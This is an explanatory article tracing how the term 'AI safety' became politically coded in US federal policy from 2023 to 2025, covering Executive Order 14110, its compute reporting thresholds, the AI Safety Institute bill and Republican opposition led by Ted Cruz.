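# How AI safety became politically coded in United States federal policy, 2023–2025

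## What AI safety meant in Washington in 2023

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. In 2023 Republicans and Democrats in Washington worked on it together, and the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, and Republican leaders were using the word to refer to over-regulation, censorship and progressive bias. The term "AI safety" seems to have become politically coded, meaning that listeners take it as a sign of the speaker's party. The extent of this is less clear, because a government can drop a word and keep doing the work, and party leaders can turn against something that their own senators and voters still want.

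In 2023, people were already using "AI safety" for two sets of concerns, and mostly different people worked on each. Part of the later dispute goes back to this ambiguity.

### Two sets of worries under one word

Catastrophic risks from AI, such as AI-aided biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control over AI, became front-page news in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

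Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and that had come to rank AI catastrophe among its top concerns. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy also funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had one, as did Democrats Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI.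 Mitt Romney, also a Republican, said that testimony on the subject "underscored the fright that exists in my soul."

Discrimination and speech harms include biased decisions and misinformation, much of it from systems already in use. Civil rights organizations and academic researchers on fairness led the work on these harms. Their main text was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. It has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. In August 2023 nine groups, among them the NAACP and Public Citizen, asked President Biden to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies and contractors. In their *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published,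 they demanded proof that a system was "effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory" before the government used it. That phrase lists safety separately from discrimination, as does the subject line of the ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023).

Vice President Kamala Harris treated discrimination as an AI safety issue. She spoke in London on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI and a day before she joined an international summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with cyberattacks and bioweapons, which people called existential threats. She then asked whether other harms were also existential for the people who suffered them, such as an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm or a young father imprisoned because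 facial recognition misidentified him. To define AI safety, she said, governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk." A White House background note, which the American Presidency Project (2023) preserves, lists defining AI safety as the speech's first goal.

The broad definition of AI safety created a political problem that was easy to miss at the time, because its two halves had different supporters. Senators of both parties had worried about catastrophic risks, but all sixteen lawmakers on a letter urging Biden to write the AI Bill of Rights into his executive order were Democrats (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). Once both halves were called "safety," a senator who disliked bias audits but didn't object to bioweapons testing had to specify which half they opposed.

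### Why the two camps disagreed

The two camps were not natural allies. After the March letter, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whose work it cited, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). She and her co-authors made the same point in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* and called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor.

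Roytburg and Miller (2025) name the arguments on each side in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The "distraction argument" against catastrophic-risk work is that money, talent and attention are finite, and devoting them to unlikely future disasters postpones justice for people whom AI harms now. The "scoping argument" against AI ethics work is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

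The distraction argument depends on attention being fixed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights, thought this was the case in Congress. He told Politico that lawmakers would give the subject "one shot" and then move on. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, answered that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time, which is true but is a weaker answer to a concern about a legislature.

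They also fought over regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so a licensing law would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would burden those rich firms and spare start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had himself opposed licensing, saying it "looks like picking winners." Republicans later emphasized the capture charge, but in 2023 the most vocal people making it were academics who wanted more regulation of AI in use.

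The camps mostly ignored each other in the research literature and were rarely openly hostile. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how much each of 3,536 papers engaged with the other camp. About 95% did not engage with it at all, and only 32 were openly confrontational.

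Researchers still disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a philosophical case for the broad sense, arguing that safety research should include bias and privacy as well as terrorism and runaway agents, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva with Serena Oduro, suggests that usage has moved toward a narrower sense. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and of 2,182 such papers only eight mentioned race. Some of that absence comes from the method, since Silva put each paper in a single class and defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about discrimination counted as ethics. Still, the paper's complaint that "safety" leaves out discrimination is the opposite of the Republican complaint of 2024 and 2025, which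 was that the term had come to include it.

### Work against authoritarian uses of AI

Anti-authoritarian AI work is research, law and advocacy meant to stop AI from helping anyone seize power or rule without accountability. Mass surveillance is the most familiar danger. Software can read everyone's messages, which no police force has enough officers to do. Another danger is the loss of human refusal as a check on power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and clerks to cooperate, but would not if machines did their jobs. Censorship through AI already existed in 2023. Matsakis described a Chinese draft document on what the government considered a safety risk in AI models. Under it, companies would sample 4,000 items from every training database and blacklist any database with more than 5% "illegal and negative information." Baidu's chatbot Ernie was refusing to answer questions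 about China's leaders. A government can therefore call censorship "safety," which is relevant when American politicians accuse AI companies of censorship in the name of safety. Anti-authoritarian work draws on both camps, on civil rights lawyers for surveillance and on catastrophic-risk researchers for the seizure of power.

### How presidents make AI policy, and unmake it

Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2023, though the number of AI bills rose from 88 to 181 in a year. Federal policy therefore came mainly from the president, through instruments that differ in how binding they are and how long they last.

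An executive order is a written directive through which a president shapes policy. The Constitution does not mention such orders, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that people accept the power to issue them as inherent in the presidency. A valid order has the force of law until someone revokes it, which the next president can do alone on the first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of George H. W. Bush's order that federal contractors tell employees the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, each within six weeks of taking office.

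Statutes and formal rules are slower to undo than executive orders. A president cannot repeal a statute, and an agency that wants to replace a formal rule must usually publish a proposal and take public comments first. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* that how easily a policy can be reversed depends on how the earlier administration made it. Most executive orders survive, and the vulnerable ones are those the next president campaigned against.

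An executive order often works through other documents. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes memos that bind agencies on how they use or buy AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards, including a framework for managing AI risks. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or some other rule requires them. The AI Bill of Rights was a guide with no legal force, and Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) reported a dispute between business and civil rights groups over whether Biden should change that. The nine groups that wrote to him in August thought neither NIST's framework nor an OMB memo was enough without an executive order behind it.

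Their reasoning rested on the purchasing power of the federal government, which is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology. A president can order agencies to buy only systems that meet certain conditions. OMB then spells out the conditions, contracting officers write them into contracts, and a company that wants the business changes its product, perhaps for all its customers. Congress does not have to pass anything. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a presidential order, and the next president can use the same power to impose opposite conditions.

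### How to tell whether a word has changed sides

Listeners guess a speaker's party from the phrases "gun safety" and "gun rights". Four kinds of evidence can help show whether "AI safety" came to work the same way: the words officials use, the names and duties of institutions, votes in Congress, and opinion among voters. These may change independently. For example, a secretary of commerce can rename an office while its staff go on testing the same models, which would change the vocabulary but little of the work. The case for political coding would be strong if officials' words, an institution's duties, roll-call votes and polls all shifted toward one party.

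Such a shift could spread through elite cues, which are signals from party leaders that supporters use to decide what they think about an unfamiliar issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) discusses research showing that on polarized issues people tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on the substance. AI in 2023 was unfamiliar enough for this to happen. More than half of the local officials in the paper's surveys felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. If cues caused the shift, Republican opinion should have moved toward the position of Republican leaders after they spoke against safety.

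### Where the parties started

The best evidence of cooperation in Congress comes from slightly later. In February 2024, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force on AI and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and its members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to the Texas conservative Michael Cloud. The task force published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations in December 2024, after Donald Trump had won the election. The Democrat Don Beyer told Anusha Mathur of NOTUS that all 24 members signed on to the recommendations. By 2026, Mathur found that views on AI in Congress largely followed party lines.

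A report is not binding, and agreeing to recommendations is easier than voting for a law. Still, in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), neither the party leaders nor the two co-chairs used the noun "safety." Jeffries referred to "safe adoption," both Democrats to "guardrails," and Obernolte to safeguarding consumers. A press release is weak evidence, but it suggests that members could agree on protections without using the word.

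Two surveys of local elected officials offer evidence of opinion outside Washington. These officials are closer to voters than members of Congress are, though hardly typical of voters. Hatz and colleagues asked 524 officials from counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 whether the government should regulate AI, then asked a new sample of 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

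| Share agreeing that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 32 | 16 |

The gap between the parties halved because Republicans changed their views. With roughly 290 Republicans and 185 Democrats in each wave, the standard error on that narrowing is about six points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The release of ChatGPT is a likely cause, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other events of that year. The parties differed less about the dangers of AI than about the remedies. Across both waves, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, and 53% expected it to weaken American democracy.

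These answers are a useful baseline because they came months before Biden signed his order, but they concern regulation, not the word "safety." The closest item was about rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair." Support was 72%, and was higher among Democrats than Republicans. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policy items, so the figure is based on about a third of the 1,028 replies. An official who wanted systems to be safe but distrusted "fair" also had no way to say so.

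## Executive Order 14110 and what it put under the word safety

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both catastrophic risks and discrimination. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and gives federal agencies deadlines of 30 to 540 days. Section 2 lists eight policy areas, and the table gives an example of the work in each.

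| Area | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | Make companies report on how they train and test the largest models |
| Innovation and competition | Speed up visas for AI experts |
| Workers | Write principles for employers on job loss, pay and monitoring |
| Equity and civil rights | Explain how housing law applies to tenant-screening software |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Track clinical errors that AI causes |
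| Privacy | Review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers |
| The government's own use of AI | Set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety |
| Leadership abroad | Plan American work on global AI standards |

The list treats safety and civil rights as separate areas. Section 4, which has "safety" in its heading, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and faked images and audio. Apart from the fakes, these topics are close to the narrow sense of AI safety. Other parts of the order fit the broad sense. "Safe" is the first word of the title, which covers all eight areas. The order's definition of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws in a system, mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs." Biden also told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set up an "AI safety program" that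 would record harm to patients, including harm caused by bias. The order therefore supports both readings, depending on whether one looks at the title or the section headings.

### The reporting duty

The order's strictest demand on private companies was in section 4.2, where Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines the term as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards before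 giving it to users.

Companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from intruders. They had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and how they protected those weights. They also had to hand over red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, this meant the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Bias is not on that interim list, though NIST could have added it later. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

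Section 4.2 let the government collect information but not block a model. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. The license that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would have gone much further.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 let Biden demand the reports without a new law. The act is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense, and it lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," including for studies of what industry can supply. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

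In a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS explained why a chatbot's test results matter to defense. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI. An unreliable model in such equipment could kill people, attackers could disable or manipulate it, and hostile states or terrorists could use similar models to develop weapons. This reasoning works well for weapons and for models that defense firms might buy. It would be much harder to apply to bias in hiring software, which is probably one reason the civil rights part of the order relied on other laws.

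### How large a model had to be

Biden set interim thresholds that Commerce could later change. The general threshold for a model was 10^26 operations, the individual arithmetic steps that computers perform while training it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous. A computing cluster met its threshold if its machines sat in one data center with fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

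GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was well below the general threshold. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* equates 10^29 operations with 5,000 times GPT-4's training, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI data cited in *GPT-4 Predictions*. The last column of the table divides each total by 10^20 to show how long the smallest reportable cluster would need at its theoretical top speed, though real training takes longer.

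| Training run | Operations | Share of general threshold | Time on the smallest reportable cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the biological threshold | 10^23 | 0.1% | 17 minutes |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0.3% | 52 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20% | 2.3 days |
| At the general threshold | 10^26 | 100% | 11.6 days |

A training run would have needed five times as much compute as GPT-4's to reach the general threshold. GPT-3's training compute was three times the lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but that threshold did not apply because GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text. BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the general threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use," and estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the conditions for reporting. Companies could still have something to report because the duty also covered planned training runs and large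 computing clusters.

The threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first model above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. By December 2025, the world's largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That equals about four runs at the threshold. If Commerce had left the threshold unchanged, a rule for a handful of companies would have covered a growing number of them.

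### Equity and civil rights

Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights," put no comparable duty on companies. Biden mostly used it to tell agencies to apply existing discrimination law to AI. The attorney general had 90 days to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices, and a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction. HHS and the Department of Agriculture had to advise states on software that helps decide who gets public benefits. Their advice had to cover appeals to a human, audits, and whether the results were equitable.

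The order relied mainly on guidance to influence private business. Biden told the Department of Housing and Urban Development to explain when tenant-screening software may violate the Fair Housing Act, for example when it rejects applicants with eviction records and, as a result, turns away far more applicants of one race than another. The guidance would not change landlords' legal obligations, but it would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about them. The Labor Department had a similar task for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators, so Biden only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to make lenders check their models for bias.

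The firmest civil rights requirements are in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. Biden told OMB to set mandatory minimum practices wherever federal AI affects people's "rights or safety." Agencies would consult the public, check the quality of the data, tell people when AI was being used, monitor the system, and offer human review of adverse decisions. They would also look for and reduce disparate impacts, where a system that seems neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. According to the order, these practices derive from the AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. The nine groups that wrote to Biden in August had asked for very similar measures. But the rules exempted AI in national security systems, which include some of the most powerful surveillance tools. Biden left those systems to a separate memorandum.

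### The administration's reasons for a broad meaning

The administration had already combined the two kinds of risk in July 2023, when it obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments. The first, under the heading "Safety," is to red-team new models, with particular attention to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination."

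The reasoning was that a company should make sure a model is safe before selling it, as with any other product. Testers who examine a model before release can check it for bias as well as for whether it would help someone make bioweapons. Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

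Vice President Harris gave another reason in her London speech. The same day, delegates from 28 countries at the British government's AI Safety Summit agreed to work together on potentially "catastrophic" risks. The summit was mainly about the most advanced models, according to *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI* (Chan and Lawless, 2023). Harris argued for a broader agenda. Besides the patient and the prisoner, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the woman and for democracy.

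Harris's argument depends on shifting the meaning of "existential" from the survival of humanity to whatever a particular person cannot do without. She said that governments had to deal with both kinds of threat before AI could be "truly safe," but not that they were equally bad. Losing a health plan is terrible, but it isn't extinction, and calling both existential doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on each. She also suggested that both arise because, without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy. If she is right, it makes sense to tackle the harms together.

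Misinformation was politically the riskiest of her examples because a government that treats false statements as a safety problem has to decide which statements are false, a point Republicans emphasized in 2024. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen doesn't require the government to take a position on anyone's opinions.

### Was it wise to join them?

There are good practical reasons to handle these harms together. The same few companies make the most capable models, and a government with access to a model before its release can test it for several harms at once. Harms that already happen also provide evidence that hypothetical disasters can't. A hospital that records each mistake its AI makes will learn a lot about how such systems fail. A broad coalition also helps in Washington, where neither civil rights groups nor biosecurity experts could count on getting a law of their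 own.

But the order made little use of these advantages. BIS collected reports on the largest models, while other departments wrote guidance on housing and hiring. The housing department did not need the results of bioweapons tests, and tenant-screening software was far below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Biden could have signed two orders on the same day, one on catastrophic risks and one on civil rights and work, and agencies could have done nearly all the same things.

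The main argument against putting security risks in the same order as civil rights and labor is that people disagree about them in different ways. Hardly anyone in Congress wants AI to help terrorists make a virus. But the parties have long disagreed about whether unequal results are enough to show discrimination, and about the role of labor unions, whose collective bargaining the order endorses in its section on principles. With everything in one order, opponents of any part had a reason to attack the whole, and a later president could revoke all of it in one line. A new president might have revoked two orders as well, but would have had to consider them separately.

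AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, objected that the July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, although existing systems were already doing harm (Help Net Security, *US companies commit to safe, transparent AI development*). This objection fits the argument that attention to future risks distracts from present harms.

Researchers on advanced AI also found the commitments too weak for their purposes. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect their decisions to release a model. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.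 The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the March 2023 letter, later commented on Commerce's proposed reporting rule. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips.

All of these critics were asking for more on their own subject, not for the two subjects to be separated. Their complaints do suggest that a broad definition of safety was not enough to satisfy either side. Combining the subjects makes most sense in the July commitments, where one team can test one model for everything on the list. In the order, combining them brought few practical benefits and considerable political risk.

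### What agencies had finished by January 2025

By the order's first anniversary, agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due by then, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The administration published this count of its own work six days before the presidential election. Many of the actions consisted of issuing a document, but much of the work was substantive.

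To address catastrophic risks, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Companies reported their red-team results, training plans and computing clusters. The new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with two leading developers and began testing major models before release. The Department of Energy tested models for risks to nuclear security. The White House science office finished a framework that encourages makers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and screen their customers. From 2025, agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework.

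Agencies also issued guidance and rules on discrimination, work and consumer protection. These included the housing guidance on tenant screening and the Labor Department's principles for employers. HHS issued a regulation under the Affordable Care Act that requires health care providers to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI in care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau approved a rule requiring home-valuation software to be fair and nondiscriminatory. OMB issued two memos, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. Agencies hired more than 250 AI specialists.

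The most important unfinished item was the rule that would have made the reporting duty permanent. BIS proposed it on September 11, 2024. Each quarter, companies would have had to email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, then answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. Models trained on biological data were to get a separate survey. BIS expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if all fifteen had to file, a small burden for firms of that size. Companies that ignored the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

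BIS took comments until October 11. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, copied the text. Commerce never finalized it. Some other work was not yet due. Biden had set a deadline of April 2025 for creating at least four new AI research institutes, and the National Science Foundation had set up two by October 2024. OMB's instructions on labeling the government's own images and recordings were due around the middle of 2025, at the end of a series of deadlines.

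When Biden left office, some of the order's protections against discrimination were more secure than its reporting on the most powerful models. HHS and the consumer bureau had put those protections into formal rules, which a new administration can't cancel with a signature. The reporting depended on the order itself and a single survey, even though senators of both parties had worried about such models.

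## The Republican case against the order in 2024

About a month after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Donald Trump promised to cancel it. Over the following year, the Republican Party put that promise in its platform, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas fought a bipartisan bill on AI testing, and the staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report on AI and censorship. These critics objected to different parts of the order for different reasons, but by the end of 2024 Cruz was putting the word "safety" in quotation marks.

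### From a rally to the party platform

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The speech covered many subjects, and Barton (2023) called it "meandering" in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*.

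The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order* quotes Trump's reason. He claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted that week to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech." In the Examiner's much milder account, Mayorkas had spoken in favor of AI and thought it was on the "right path" to dealing with its risks, including misinformation.

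The Republican National Committee's executive committee adopted the party's platform on July 8, 2024, and convention delegates approved it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Two sentences of the platform address AI (Republican Party, 2024). In the first, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous" and said hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology." In the second, they supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

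Since Iowa, Republicans had folded the censorship complaint into a broader charge of left-wing ideology and added a separate charge that the order harmed innovation. "Radical Leftwing ideas" is a hostile but recognizable description of the order's sections on equity and labor unions. It poorly describes asking a company whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, but the promise to repeal the whole order covered that too. The party had no general objection to the word "safety", since the platform's next item is headed "Expanding Freedom, Prosperity and Safety in Space."

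### A bipartisan bill for the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tested new models for the Commerce Department, existed only by executive action, so a new president could close it. On April 18, 2024, senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to establish it in law. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill's nine eventual sponsors, who were four Democrats (Maria Cantwell, John Hickenlooper, Ben Ray Luján and Chuck Schumer), four Republicans (Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds) and one independent (Kyrsten Sinema).

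Cantwell and Young proposed a revised bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The institute's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. NIST and the Energy Department would also run a testing program with the national laboratories. The program would prioritize security weaknesses, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies could submit their models voluntarily, and the institute would gain no new enforcement powers. On testing, the bill kept close to the narrow sense of AI safety. Officials could add other capabilities to the list, but the sections on the institute and the testing program do not require tests for bias or misinformation.

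OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, Transformer reported. More than 45 companies, technology organizations and AI safety advocates had urged senators to pass it, according to *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Her staff promised "rigorous testing for advanced AI models" in the release, but in her quoted remarks Blackburn talked about the Oak Ridge laboratory in her state, fentanyl detection and border security, and did not use the word "safety."

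### What Cruz tried to change

The Senate Commerce Committee took up the bill on July 31, 2024, in a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. Cruz, the ranking member (the committee's senior Republican), had filed dozens of amendments to the measures on the agenda. One of them, which Axios described before the meeting, had no co-sponsors and would have replaced the whole bill. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations from Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights or similar documents, and required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

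Cruz also tried and failed to remove the provision establishing the institute and to stop the president from regulating or overseeing AI "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress." According to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the meeting, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), the committee rejected Republican amendments mostly along party lines. Most of Cruz's Republican colleagues therefore voted with him on at least some of these amendments, even though several Republican senators were sponsoring the bill.

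Cruz won an amendment against equity provisions. It required the president to prohibit federal agencies from advising that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments," as Transformer quotes it. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that agencies' AI policies also could not include guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Few agencies would have wanted to issue such guidance, so the ban on equity assessments was the part with practical consequences, because Biden had told agencies to look for disparate impacts in their own AI. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that Cruz's aim was to undo protections in the order.

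The committee approved the amended bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). A voice vote does not record how each member voted, so it shows only that nobody who objected insisted on a count. The recorded vote that day on the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power, is a better measure of Republican opinion. The bill passed 19 to 7, and Democrats and Sinema held 14 seats, so at least five Republicans must have voted for it. Although that bill was about research, the vote shows that Cruz did not lead a united party against federal involvement in AI.

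After the committee adopted the equity amendment, the bill still provided for an AI Safety Institute and tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but it barred the equity work that the Biden administration had combined with them. A senator who disliked bias audits but didn't object to bioweapons testing could now support the bill.

The full Senate never voted on the bill. Cantwell reported it on December 18, 2024, and it went on the Senate calendar as number 725, where The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) still shows it. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, probably mostly for lack of floor time. DLA Piper had warned in August that the election would leave very little. The equity amendment is unlikely to have made Democrats more eager to pass the bill quickly. In 2026 FedScoop reported that Congress had still not authorized the testing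 center, by then renamed.

### Regulatory capture

Cruz's main argument, in his opening statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was that the push for AI regulation was "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture." He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate how dangerous their products are, and that their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks and bills for "responsible" AI. The companies then applaud the new bureaucracy, which, he argued, protects them from smaller competitors and drives innovation to China.

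Academics who wanted more regulation had made a similar charge in 2023, and some of the facts fit. The largest AI companies supported the bill. Open Philanthropy, which had ties to leading AI companies, had funded the salaries of fellows in the offices of two of the bill's Republican sponsors, Young and Rounds. An unnamed senior Republican aide pointed Axios to people the Biden administration had hired from the technology industry.

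The problem with Cruz's argument is its last step. Regulation protects established firms when compliance costs newcomers more, but the bill required nothing of either, and a start-up could ignore the institute. The order did require reports, but from fifteen companies at most. Raji's 2023 warning was about licensing, which neither the order nor the bill included.

Cantwell replied that the institute was developing "voluntary guidelines and tests" and would bring in experts from companies and government to promote voluntary standards. This addresses the charge of heavy-handed regulation better than the charge of capture. Companies that help write voluntary standards can write ones that suit them, and may endorse a voluntary institute to avoid a compulsory one. The bill would also have given companies some control over what the public could learn, by exempting any material they "deemed confidential"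 from release under the Freedom of Information Act. If this is capture, the remedy is more disclosure or stricter rules, but Cruz was asking for neither.

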